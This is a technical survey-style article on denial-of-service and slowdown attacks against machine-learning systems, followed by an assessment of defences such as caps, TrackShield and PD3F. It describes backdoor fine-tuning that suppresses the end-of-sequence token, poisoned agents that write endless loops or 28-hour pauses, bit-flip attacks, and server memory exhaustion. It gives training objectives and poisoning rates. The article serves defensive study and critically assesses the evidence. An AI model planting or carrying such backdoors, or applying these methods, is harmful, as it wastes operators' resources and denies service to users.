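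The trigger raised energy use by only 1.1% to 1.4%, although the researchers call the attack highly effective. With MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, planting the backdoor raised energy use on ordinary images by more than the trigger then added, and accuracy on images with the trigger was 12 percentage points below a normal network's. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use more energy on images with a trigger, but a 1% increase would hardly matter to a victim.

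Backdoors can slow a system more when the amount of computation it does varies more between inputs. Gu and colleagues describe one that makes an object detector spend longer on non-maximum suppression when the trigger is present. Another targets driving systems in which a vision-language model plans the car's actions. The attacker trains the model to write abnormally long responses, which delay the plan, when the camera image contains a certain pattern of reflections. Reflections are common on roads, so a person looking at the image might not find the trigger suspicious.

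### Language models trained not to stop

Language models often refuse requests for extremely long texts or stop writing early. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) sent 125 such requests to seven models and got average outputs of roughly 2,000 tokens or less. They suspected that a model rarely writes anything longer than the longest example in its fine-tuning data, and that adding one very long example would remove this limit.

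To test this, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which repeated a short text up to the output limit of 16,384 tokens. The training cost less than a dollar. When they asked the poisoned model to repeat something thousands of times, its output always reached the limit, whereas the output of a model trained on ten clean examples averaged 489 tokens. The poisoned model's answers to ordinary questions kept the same length and quality.

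This attack is weaker than it may seem. The test requests were for between 13,386 and 16,833 repetitions, so a model that complied would have come close to the limit anyway. Training had mostly removed the model's reluctance to comply. Somebody still has to send such a request, and an operator could easily recognise it.

Gao and colleagues also studied an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download. This attacker can use an innocent-looking phrase as the trigger and change the training formula. For the poisoned examples, training minimises

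usual error + λ · average of log p(end)

where p(end) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at each position. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the models produced the following average numbers of tokens on one set of instructions.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 129 | 133 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 110 | 147 | 13,658 |
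| LLaMA-3-8B | 145 | 164 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 115 | 137 | 16,384 |

Poisoning 0.1% of the examples made every triggered output reach the limit on LLaMA-2-7B. Merely deleting the end-of-sequence token from the poisoned examples had almost no effect on three of the four models.

The same method can make agents get stuck. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, two coding agents always wrote a program with an endless loop when the trigger appeared. With 20% poisoned, agents that operate a computer learned to run a command that pauses for 99,999 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, and the attack worked in 90% to 100% of cases. The pause delays the user but uses hardly any computation.

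Gu and colleagues state that the attack survives safety training based on human feedback. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't support this claim, because they poisoned the models after safety training and did not repeat the training. Whether later training would remove the backdoor is an open question.

Attackers can plant a slowdown through safety training, which typically relies on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tampers with those judgements so that the model writes longer answers when a question contains the trigger word "How".

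### One to four flipped bits

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lengthens a model's outputs by changing single bits of its weights in memory. The paper assumes that the attacker uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same physical machine as the model.

Flipping bits at random usually makes a language model crash or write gibberish. BitHydra changes only the weights that produce the end-of-sequence token's score. The model multiplies each of these weights by one of its internal values and adds up the results to get the score, and a higher score makes the token more likely.

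Suppose the model stores a weight for the end-of-output token as the 8-bit number 5. Flipping its sign bit turns it into −123, a change of −128. If the stored numbers represent hundredths and the weight is multiplied by an internal value of 2, the token's score falls by 2.56, and the odds of ending the output at that point fall by a factor of about 13. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change.

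Yan and colleagues find the best bit by treating the bits as numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets them use gradients. They then flip each of the most promising bits and measure the output length. They keep the best flip and repeat the search if one flip isn't enough.

Flipping one to four bits in the weights caused endless generation in ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B, a single flip made the response to every test prompt reach the output limit.

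Yan and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the text stays fluent, but an operator who monitors output length should notice almost at once if every answer to every user runs to the limit. They also say that attackers who slow a model through its inputs have to pay for the long outputs themselves. That isn't true when attackers plant decoys in web pages that other people's models read.

Rowhammer can also slow down object detectors. According to Gu and colleagues, *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* reached a 20.4-fold slowdown by flipping 31 bits in parameters that affect non-maximum suppression. The added delay was at most 71.6 milliseconds, so the normal time must have been under 4 milliseconds.

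### How an attacker could get access

Publishing a tampered model is probably the easiest way to plant a slowdown. Anyone can upload a model to a public site, and people who download it rarely check its energy use or search for triggers. The attacker has to persuade them to choose it over the original, and a backdoor works only if someone also supplies the trigger.

An attacker who only contributes training data needs less access, but there is less evidence that this works. In the GPT-4o test, the attacker supplied all ten examples, whereas a real contributor might supply a handful among thousands. Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, kept the usual training formula, and got outputs averaging 3,887 tokens from LLaMA-2-7B. But the poisoned examples lacked the end-of-sequence token, and a company that formats its own training data would probably add it back.

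A dishonest training company could easily carry out sponge poisoning, but it would risk its business to raise the customer's energy use by at most about 57%. Dishonest participants in federated learning risk less because they are harder to identify. Gu and colleagues mention EvoWeight, an attack by such participants that raises the power consumption of honest ones.

Rowhammer is the most demanding route, because the attacker has to know the model's weights, rent space on the right machine and flip exactly the right bits. A small open model on a shared cloud server might be exposed, but a leading company's model is a much harder target because its weights are secret and it runs on the company's own servers. The damage is also easier to undo than damage from poisoned training. The file on disk remains intact, so the operator can restore the model by reloading it, as long as the system doesn't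 reuse the corrupted copy in memory.

### What an output limit can still do

A model that never produces the end-of-sequence token still stops if the software running it enforces an output limit. Gu and colleagues note this about BitHydra, and it applies equally to poisoned language models. The 16,384 tokens in Gao and colleagues' tests were the limit they had set, and a lower one would have shortened the outputs. An output limit doesn't help against an agent's endless program or 28-hour pause. Stopping those requires a time limit on the commands the agent runs.

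Even with a limit, a tampered model can overload a service if the operator bought servers expecting few requests to reach the limit, because a flipped bit can make every request reach it at once.

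## When a costly request slows down other users

Most papers on slowdown attacks measure how much extra work one input causes. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that few also report enough information to judge whether the service running the model would fail. A tenfold slowdown may go unnoticed in one system and make another unusable.

### Share of the total time, and slack

Take a machine that handles one input at a time, in several stages. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times as slow, the total time grows by a factor of

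1 + f · (A − 1)

SlowTrack's averages were 453.8 for the tracker and 28.4 for the whole camera pipeline. The formula then implies that tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's time. This is only an illustration, because the averages mix several trackers and GPUs. The formula also assumes the stages run one after another. A stage that runs alongside a slower one adds nothing to the total until it becomes the slowest.

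Whether the delay matters depends on the deadline. If the system normally takes a time T and has to finish within D, it misses the deadline only when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a camera pipeline takes 20 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, leaving 13 milliseconds of slack. A stage that takes 6% of the processing time would have to run almost 12 times as slowly before the pipeline missed its deadline, while a stage that takes 60% would only have to run slightly more than twice as slowly. Many attacks also have a limit on how much they can slow a stage, such as the maximum number of boxes a detector can output. If that limit is below the slowdown needed to miss the deadline, even a perfectly optimised attack causes no missed deadlines.

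One late frame may be harmless, but delays can accumulate. If frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and each takes 41 milliseconds to process, each frame adds 8 milliseconds of delay, and after 100 frames the system is reacting to a scene that is about 0.8 seconds old. Software that discards old frames avoids this lag but processes fewer frames. The consequences also depend on what the system does with a late result. A car may stop safely when its perception falls behind, which makes it temporarily unusable, or it may keep driving and risk a crash.

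### Models that create work for other models

In many systems, one model's output determines how much work later models do. A traffic camera might run an object detector first, then send each person to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems in *AESOP*. In one of their setups, reading a plate took about 332 billion arithmetic operations and recognising a face about 10 billion, so each phantom car the detector reported wasted 32 times as much computation as a phantom person.

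AESOP estimates the route through the models on which an attacker could cause the most computation. It then alters the picture so that the detector reports many objects of the kind that take this route. Earlier attacks on detectors, such as Overload, are designed only to produce as many boxes as possible. The table compares AESOP with the best of three such attacks, all computed with full knowledge of the models and the same limit on pixel changes.

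| System | Normal time | Time under AESOP | Factor for time | Factor for arithmetic | Best earlier attack, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife monitoring | 0.021 s | 8.80 s | 419 | 2,028 | 22 |
| Expressway surveillance | 0.022 s | 5.80 s | 263 | 2,407 | 117 |
| Traffic monitoring | 0.045 s | 13.65 s | 303 | 329 | 103 |
| Smart home | 5.74 s | 11.67 s | 2.0 | 870 | 7.5 |
| Missing-child alerts | 5.04 s | 24.74 s | 4.9 | 622 | 112 |

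The last two systems end with a large language model, which takes up most of their normal running time and receives only a short summary of the other models' results. AESOP added similar delays in the smart home (5.9 seconds) and in wildlife monitoring (8.8 seconds), but it slowed the first by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 419, because wildlife monitoring normally takes much less time.

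Li and colleagues conclude that the smart home's operator would notice little delay while the computing bill grew several hundredfold. The bill would probably grow much less than that, because their count of the smart home's normal operations seems to leave out the language model, which needs the most computation. They count 3.25 billion operations in total, but a language model with 70 billion parameters, the size they used, needs about 140 billion to generate one token.

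An attack that adds more arithmetic can cause a shorter delay than one that adds less. In another test on the traffic system, phantom cars increased the arithmetic 983-fold and raised the time to 3.9 seconds. Phantom people increased the arithmetic only 336-fold but raised the time to 13.7 seconds, because the system handled the many small face-recognition jobs largely one after another.

The five systems in the table used untrained or partly trained models, so the number of phantoms may not be realistic. A second version of the traffic system used fully trained models and is better evidence. In that version, ten attacked images raised the number of plate-reading jobs from 6 to 9,315, and throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second.

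The researchers also mixed attacked images with normal ones. A single attacked image among 100 cut throughput from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second, so processing everyone's images took about twice as long. With ten attacked images, throughput fell to 0.037.

Operators often limit how many jobs can wait between two models and discard the rest. With a limit of 100, throughput recovered to between 0.29 and 0.40 images per second, but the system discarded about 96% of the detected objects. Li and colleagues warn that a traffic camera set up this way would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. They are extrapolating, since nearly all the objects discarded in this test were phantoms. But the limit applies to phantoms and real cars alike, so the system would probably discard many real cars too.

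### Why waiting times rise sharply near full capacity

When several users share a machine, one user's extra work can delay the others. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies small devices that classify images and send the uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. A device sends an image when the probabilities of its two most likely labels are too close. Hong and colleagues had tested DeepSloth in a similar arrangement, but they measured the network delay, not the queue in the cloud.

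The devices normally sent 46.3% of the images to the cloud. Small changes to the pixels raised this to 99.9%, so the cloud received 2.16 times as many requests from the attacked devices, although they handled no more images than before. The effect on other users depends on how busy the cloud already is.

For a simple queue with one server, the average wait is

wait = ρ / (μ · (1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and ρ is its utilisation, the share of that capacity in use. The formula assumes random arrivals, randomly varying processing times and an unlimited queue. In GateDrain, the cloud model took 27.4 milliseconds per image, so μ is about 36.5. The table applies the formula to devices that handle 50 images per second in total, when different shares of those images come from an attacker.

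| Attacker's share of images | Cloud requests per second | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 63% | 47 ms |
| 20% | 28.4 | 78% | 96 ms |
| 40% | 33.8 | 93% | 344 ms |
| 48% | 36.0 | 98.5% | 1.8 s |

The first 5.4 extra requests per second lengthen the average wait by about 50 milliseconds, and the next 5.4 lengthen it by about 250 more. The second increase is larger because requests arrive unevenly. The server works through a sudden cluster of requests in the quiet moments that follow, and it has hardly any quiet moments when it is close to full capacity. When the attacker's share reaches about 50%, requests arrive as fast as the server can process them, and a queue with no size limit would keep growing.

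The researchers simulated a queue that holds at most 64 requests, using processing times measured on an A100 GPU. When half the images came from the attacker, the 99th percentile delay for normal users' cloud requests (the delay that only the slowest 1% exceed) rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of about 10.5.

The size of the queue largely determines the second number. A request that joins a nearly full queue has to wait for about 64 requests at 27.4 milliseconds each, or 1.75 seconds. A longer queue would have increased delays but turned away fewer requests.

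The slowdown factor also depends on when requests arrive. Across four arrival patterns, the delay under attack was always between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds, but the normal delay ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds, so the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8.

Control of half of all traffic is a lot to assume of an attacker, but a smaller share is enough on a busier cloud server. At 70 images per second, the server would normally run at 88% of its capacity, and an attacker with 11% of the traffic could use up the rest. At 30 images per second, the server would reach only 82% of its capacity even if every image came from the attacker.

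To reach 99.9%, an attacker needs the weights of the device's model. An attacker who could only observe whether the device used the cloud still raised the share of images sent there to 88.5%, with at most 31 attempts per image. Someone free to choose the images wouldn't need to alter them, since almost half of ordinary photographs already go to the cloud. The main uncertainty is how a real service would behave, because the simulation left out network delays and any extra servers the operator might add.

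### How language-model servers share a GPU

A language-model server also has a queue, but it works on many requests at once. For each request, the GPU first processes the prompt, handling many tokens in parallel at a speed that depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic. It then generates the response, producing one token per request in each round and spending most of its time reading the model's weights and the KV cache from memory. Serving several requests together saves time because the GPU can read the weights once per round for all of them.

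The KV cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far in every layer of the model. To generate the next token, the model compares it with the stored keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the memory this takes for each token as

2 × layers × KV heads × size of each head × bytes per number

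KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers, each with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the keys and values for each token take 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, so a request with 8,000 tokens takes about 1.2 gigabytes.

Wang and colleagues ran this model on an L40S, a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and let the server use 90% of that memory. The weights take roughly 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 180,000 tokens. That is enough for 180 requests of 1,000 tokens each, but only 22 requests of 8,000 tokens each.

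Some older servers processed requests in fixed batches and started the next batch only when the longest request had finished. Suppose one answer in a batch has 50 tokens, another has 5,000, and the server adds a token to each unfinished answer every 30 milliseconds. The short answer is complete after 1.5 seconds, but its place in the batch stays empty for about two and a half more minutes while other users wait in the queue. With continuous batching, the server gives that place to a waiting request as soon as the short answer is complete.

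Two measurements describe the delay a user notices. The time to first token covers waiting in the queue and processing the prompt. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens once the answer begins.

### Long outputs that barely delay other users

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that lengthen outputs slow down other users of a server with continuous batching. They ran Qwen3-8B on one L40S GPU with vLLM, a widely used server program, and a batch of 16 requests. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes models repeat themselves. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%.

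The researchers explain this with an upper limit. As long as the server has free memory and spare capacity, a hostile request delays the start of another user's answer by an average of at most

time to process the hostile prompt / number of places in the batch

If the prompt takes 100 milliseconds to process and the batch has 16 places, this is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile output doesn't appear in the formula because a long answer occupies only one place, while the other 15 continue to become free.

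Long outputs can use up the batch's spare capacity, however. The average number of occupied places equals the number of requests that arrive per second multiplied by the average number of seconds each one stays. If a hostile request arrives every 20 seconds and stays for 160, hostile requests occupy eight places on average. If each stayed for 400 seconds, they would need 20 places, more than the batch has, and other users' requests would have to queue.

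Other users' time per output token rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds. All the running requests share the GPU's connection to its memory, and in every round the GPU reads all their caches. Wang and colleagues timed the individual operations and found that the one that reads the cache took longer as the cache filled, while others, such as rescaling values, took about the same time.

### When the cache memory is full

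The experiment with 16 places probably never ran out of memory. Sixteen requests of 8,000 tokens need about 128,000 tokens of cache, roughly 70% of what was available. A server that accepts more requests at once can run out of memory, and then other users wait much longer.

New requests stop entering first. vLLM normally admits them in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into the free memory, the server also holds back all the smaller ones behind it, even those that would fit. The failure condition is therefore

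memory held by running requests > total cache memory − memory needed by the next request

Running requests each grow by one token per round. When no memory is left for them, the server evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. Depending on the version, the server either moves the evicted request's cache to the computer's ordinary memory or deletes it. If it deletes the cache, it must reprocess the prompt and all the text generated so far before continuing the request. For long texts, this work can grow with the square of the length, so a little extra memory use by one customer can cause a lot of repeated work for another.

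Wang and colleagues designed the Fill and Squeeze attack to keep a server in this state. The table shows other users' average time to first token in seconds. It lists ExtendAttack, which makes models decode scrambled questions, both alone and as part of Fill and Squeeze.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
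| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

LoopLLM, which had barely affected other users in the first experiment, made them wait 12 times as long on Qwen3-8B and caused 1,104 evictions. Wang and colleagues' own results therefore show that long outputs leave other users unharmed only while the server has memory and places to spare.

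Waits varied widely around these averages. With plain requests on Qwen3-8B, the 99th percentile was about 400 seconds. The slowest 1% of requests therefore account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the average, and many other users waited much less than 11 seconds. Once an answer began, its tokens also arrived more slowly, at an average of 194 milliseconds each instead of 35.

The paper gives two ranges for the increase in time to first token. The abstract gives 75 to 742 times compared with normal operation, which matches the plain requests on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. For the DeepSeek model, the factor was 68. The introduction gives 20 to 280 times compared with earlier attacks. The table doesn't support 20 as a minimum, because on the DeepSeek model even the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze made users wait only 1.2 times as long as ExtendAttack alone.

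The attack failed on some servers. When the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength no longer worked because the cache had far more room. On Llama-3.1-8B, which tended to stop early and had a limit of 8,192 tokens, other users waited no longer than usual.

The attacker also has to estimate how full the memory is from the timing of the responses they receive, which requires practice on the same model and the same type of GPU. The estimates were right 87% of the time in the laboratory, but only 68% on a commercial service that divided its traffic between two servers. Wang and colleagues observed that service but did not attack it.

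Busy periods make the attack easier, as with GateDrain. In a test based on recorded traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at peak times, when ordinary users had already filled part of the memory. At the prices the researchers assumed, the Fill and Squeeze runs in the table cost the attacker less than a dollar each on average. The researchers also assumed that the server sets no memory limit for each customer and never lets a small request overtake a large one, but operators can change both settings.

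### Tests in which long outputs did delay others

When SGLang, another server program, admits a request, it reserves memory for up to 4,096 tokens of future output. This lowers the risk of running out of memory later, but new requests start queueing earlier. About 44 reservations of that size would fill a server with room for 180,000 tokens, even if the answers turned out to be short.

On SGLang, attacks that only lengthen outputs were sometimes as harmful as Fill and Squeeze. With Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised the average time to first token to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. Even Engorgio, which had no effect on Gemma3-12B under vLLM, raised it to 201 seconds.

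Miao and colleagues also found an effect on vLLM. They sent 20 requests per minute to a server running the small reasoning model R1-7b, and one request in ten came from their Chatter Attack. The time to first token doubled or tripled, and throughput fell from about 80 tokens per second to under 60. The server also built up a backlog and used much more of its cache memory, so it may have had less spare capacity than the one in Wang and colleagues' first experiment. If the normal wait was about a tenth of a second, as on Wang and colleagues' servers, users would hardly notice if it tripled.

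*ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that only ten hostile requests per minute made a server break down completely. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer GPUs from 2018, with the general-purpose Transformers library. Each request caused about four minutes of computation, so about 40 would have been running at any time even if they had not slowed one another down. After 80 requests, the GPUs ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

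This older server had very little capacity. It still slowed considerably when the researchers limited every answer to 256 tokens. Ten answers of that length per minute come to at most 43 tokens per second, and Wang and colleagues' L40S normally generated about 29 per second for each user. Ten ordinary questions a minute might also have overloaded the older server.

*ThinkTrap* reports that the attack also worked in a second test on powerful hardware, a server with eight Ascend 910B processors, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter model and processed requests strictly in order of arrival. At the same rate of ten hostile requests per minute, the service collapsed after several tens of them, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers.

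## Defences and what they cost

Some defences limit how much work a system can do, while others try to recognise or neutralise the inputs that cause the work. The difference matters most against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and redesigns the attack to get around it. Gu and colleagues found in their survey that most published defences reduce the average amount of work or detect unusual behaviour, and few set a maximum amount of work.

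### Limits on what goes in and what comes out

An admission cap limits the number of items that enter a compute-heavy step, and an emission cap limits the number of results that leave it. Only an admission cap reliably limits the computation in that step.

Suppose an attack makes an object detector propose 19,000 boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then has up to about 180 million pairs to compare. An admission cap that lets in only the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes cuts this to 499,500. The ten-box limit that EVADE tested is an emission cap, which limits the boxes NMS returns, so it does little to reduce NMS's work. A program that stopped after keeping ten boxes would need at most 190,000 comparisons, but according to the survey, the widely used software from Ultralytics, which publishes several YOLO detectors, computes the full result before applying the limit.

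For a text generator, the two kinds of cap are nearly the same. Each token takes one round of generation, so an output limit of 1,000 tokens is also a limit of 1,000 rounds. This doesn't limit the work of reading the prompt, so the operator needs a separate limit on prompt length.

An operator can also limit the running time directly. The Ultralytics software does this by leaving the remaining images in a batch unprocessed once it has run for too long. Researchers have also proposed versions of NMS that take the same time for every input. An attacker could then no longer affect the running time, but every image would take as long as the slowest one.

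### Why a limit needs no detector

A cap of 1,000 boxes applies to every input, so it works without identifying which inputs are hostile. An attacker can get past a detector of hostile inputs by altering an input until the detector accepts it, but no alteration can get more than 1,000 boxes past the cap.

Limits also disrupt legitimate use when normal inputs exceed them. A cap on boxes can make a system miss pedestrians in a crowded scene. According to the survey, the caps tested in *TrackFlood* let through only 42% to 67% of the boxes in normal operation. A token limit can cut off a hard question before the model answers, so the user pays for the reasoning without getting an answer. A limit on each customer's requests turns away legitimate heavy users.

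Limits disrupt normal use least where that use has a natural maximum. A road scene can contain only so many objects, but nobody knows how hard the next question to a language model will be. In Miao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally wrote about 240 tokens for a school mathematics problem and 5,980 for a computing task in a terminal. A limit of 3,000 tokens would hardly affect the school problems but would probably cut off many of the terminal tasks. An operator who knows what each application is for can set a separate limit for each.

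### TrackShield

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put admission caps inside the tracker, where the phantom tracks of the SlowTrack attack build up. Their tracker, ByteTrack, compares tracks with boxes in three stages per frame. TrackShield limits both the tracks and the boxes that enter each stage, keeping the longest-established tracks and the highest-scoring boxes. The researchers set each cap at about the 99th percentile of the normal count. In the main test, this allowed at most

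24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per frame. Without the caps, 1,678 tracks and 500 boxes could produce 839,000 pairs in a single stage.

TrackShield also monitors statistics such as the number of tracks and the share that are matched. When a frame looks unusual, TrackShield admits at most 15 new tracks. When three of the last five frames look unusual, it also deletes tracks that are probably phantoms because they have at least two of three traits (new, rarely matched, low in confidence). An attacker might fool the monitoring, but the caps still apply to every frame.

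The table gives results on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The researchers used a 50-millisecond deadline because their pipeline took longer than 33 milliseconds even without an attack.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
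| Attack, monitor only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone removed 91% of the tracking time, but most frames were still late. Tracks that the caps exclude from a comparison stay in memory, and the tracker still has to update them.

With the full defence, the tracker held fewer tracks than in normal operation, because TrackShield deletes nearly every new track during an attack, including those of real objects. In a separate accuracy test, the protected tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real object positions. The unprotected tracker missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. A car with TrackShield would therefore get its tracking results on time, but they would be almost empty. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt result at least gives a backup system the chance to respond. That helps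 only if the backup system can detect that the tracker has missed objects, since an empty result could also mean that the road is clear.

In normal operation, TrackShield adds about a millisecond per frame and lowers a standard accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. A more sensitive monitor setting lowered the score to 17.43, so the operator has to tune the monitor carefully. The researchers set the caps using normal frames from the same video they tested on. The caps would discard more real objects on a street that becomes busier than expected.

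Another test showed that caps don't limit work done before they apply. The tracker BoT-SORT can use re-identification, in which a network computes a description of each detected object's appearance so that the tracker can recognise it later. This happens before the boxes reach TrackShield's caps. The attack raised the tracking time from 0.11 to 26.65 seconds per frame. TrackShield's caps limited the comparisons as intended and reduced the time to 10.94 seconds, but re-identification took 10.85 of those seconds. Capping the boxes as they leave the detector would limit re-identification too.

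The researchers computed the attack against the unprotected tracker and let the attack change pixels without limit. An adaptive attacker couldn't exceed the cap of 564 pairs but could target steps that have no cap.

### PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for language-model servers that gives each customer a reputation. After each request, the system records the running time, the peak memory and GPU use, and the lengths of the prompt and output. It then computes how heavy the request was compared with the average normal request, and how closely its pattern of resource use resembles a normal one. If the request looks abnormal on both measures, the customer's reputation drops sharply. The system serves customers with the highest reputations first. Customers who have waited a long time gradually regain their starting reputation.

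Reputation also determines how much a customer's model may write before the software intervenes:

soft limit = lowest limit + (reputation / starting reputation) × (output limit − lowest limit)

The lowest limit is twice the average output length. If the average is 300 tokens and the output limit is 4,096, a customer whose reputation has halved gets 600 + 0.5 × (4,096 − 600) = 2,348 tokens. Beyond that point, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text is repetitive, but the model can still continue to the output limit.

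The tests covered six models and three attacks: optimised token strings, automatically written prompts in ordinary language (AutoDoS), and the poisoned fine-tuning of Gao and colleagues. In most cases, the server completed more than four times as many normal requests per minute as one that handled requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as one that let customers take turns.

These gains probably overstate the benefit on a server with continuous batching. The researchers set the system to serve one request at a time, so one long answer delays every request behind it. They say this setting makes the defence most effective.

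Zhang and colleagues say that PD3F preserves normal performance. Without an attack, its throughput for five of the six models was between 5% lower and 24% higher than when requests were served in order of arrival. For Llama-70B, however, throughput was 40% lower, at 0.38 requests per minute instead of 0.63.

PD3F acts only after it has measured the resources a request used, and new customers start with a full reputation. So an attacker who keeps opening accounts could probably send a resource-heavy request from each. The researchers didn't adapt any of the attacks to the defence.

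### Controls on reasoning

The strictest way to shorten a model's reasoning is a token limit that the software enforces during generation. The limit holds for every input, including attacks not yet invented, but it can cut off legitimate reasoning.

A statistical stopping rule is meant to end reasoning when more of it is unlikely to help. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) pause the model after each paragraph of reasoning, make it give a provisional answer and measure its confidence. Reasoning stops if the confidence exceeds an upper threshold or falls below a lower one, which rises as the model uses more tokens. A model that makes no progress on an impossible problem therefore stops early too.

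The operator chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and the method sets the thresholds using questions with known answers. It adds a safety margin, because a small sample can look better than the true rate, and aims for

probability that (true error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the thresholds keep the error rate at or below 10%. The operator can set separate targets for two kinds of error: confident wrong answers and solvable problems that the model abandoned. In 40 trials on competition mathematics, each using 50 questions to set the thresholds, the error rates consistently stayed below their targets. Without the safety margin, the rates often exceeded the targets.

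The lower threshold saved the most when at least half the problems were beyond the model. It might therefore help against attacks that use broken problems, but Wang and colleagues tested only ordinary mathematics and science questions. The guarantee assumes that later questions resemble those used to set the thresholds, but an attacker deliberately sends unusually long problems. When the researchers set the thresholds on short problems and tested on long ones, control over abandoned problems became less reliable. The method also limits errors rather than tokens, so a puzzle that slowly raises the model's confidence could still make the model use the maximum number of tokens.

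*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) combines a hard token limit to control computation with a separate decision about whether to show the finished answer. That decision controls how often the system gives a wrong answer.

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. CoT-Valve finds a direction in the model's weights that controls the length of its reasoning. According to the survey, it shortened the reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. That result is for normal questions, and the training doesn't prevent an unusual question from producing 20,000 tokens.

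The weakest defence is to ask for brevity in the prompt. One such method, Concise CoT, made responses about 48% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But the model may still produce a long response, and an attacker who writes the prompt can leave the request out.

Gu and colleagues note that these methods may weaken attacks such as *OverThink* and *ReasoningBomb*, but that researchers still need to test this against adaptive attackers. Until then, only the enforced limit gives an operator a dependable maximum.

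### Budgets for a whole task

An agent can stay within the limit on each reply and still use a great many tokens by making more requests. Even a limit on the number of requests leaves a lot of room, because the agent rereads the conversation each time. Suppose an operator allows 20 requests per task, with at most 4,096 tokens per reply, 2,000 per tool result and 2,000 of instructions. The agent can then write 81,920 tokens and read

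20 × 2,000 + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) × 6,096 = 1,198,240

tokens without exceeding any of the limits.

A task-wide budget keeps one balance for all the steps in a task. Before each request, the software checks that the balance covers the request's maximum possible cost, and afterwards it subtracts the actual cost. The budget has to cover the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, plus any tool fees. An agent that starts other agents has to share its balance with them. If each agent could start two more with full budgets, there would be 2,047 budgets after ten rounds of delegation.

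The budget protects whoever is paying, but the user may still not get an answer. In the tool attack by Zhou and colleagues, a task that ran out of money before the last unnecessary step would end without a result. The operator could reduce the damage by also limiting how much of the budget any one tool may use.

The same problem affects other systems with several stages. According to the survey, an attacker can stay within the limit at every stage and still overload the whole system. The survey found no defence that researchers had tested across several stages and judged by the final outcome, such as crashes avoided or useful requests completed.

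### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. DefQ, designed against DeepSloth, uses JPEG compression, which many cameras already perform. JPEG describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the software rounds to the nearest 10, it stores a strength of 42 as 40. An attacker who changes the strength from 42 to 44 has no effect, because the software stores 44 as 40 too.

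DefQ's developers studied which patterns DeepSloth changes and chose the rounding to remove those changes. According to the survey, this brought the share of images that exit early back to at least 85% on three networks. The developers also conjectured that this kind of cleaning would survive adaptive attacks.

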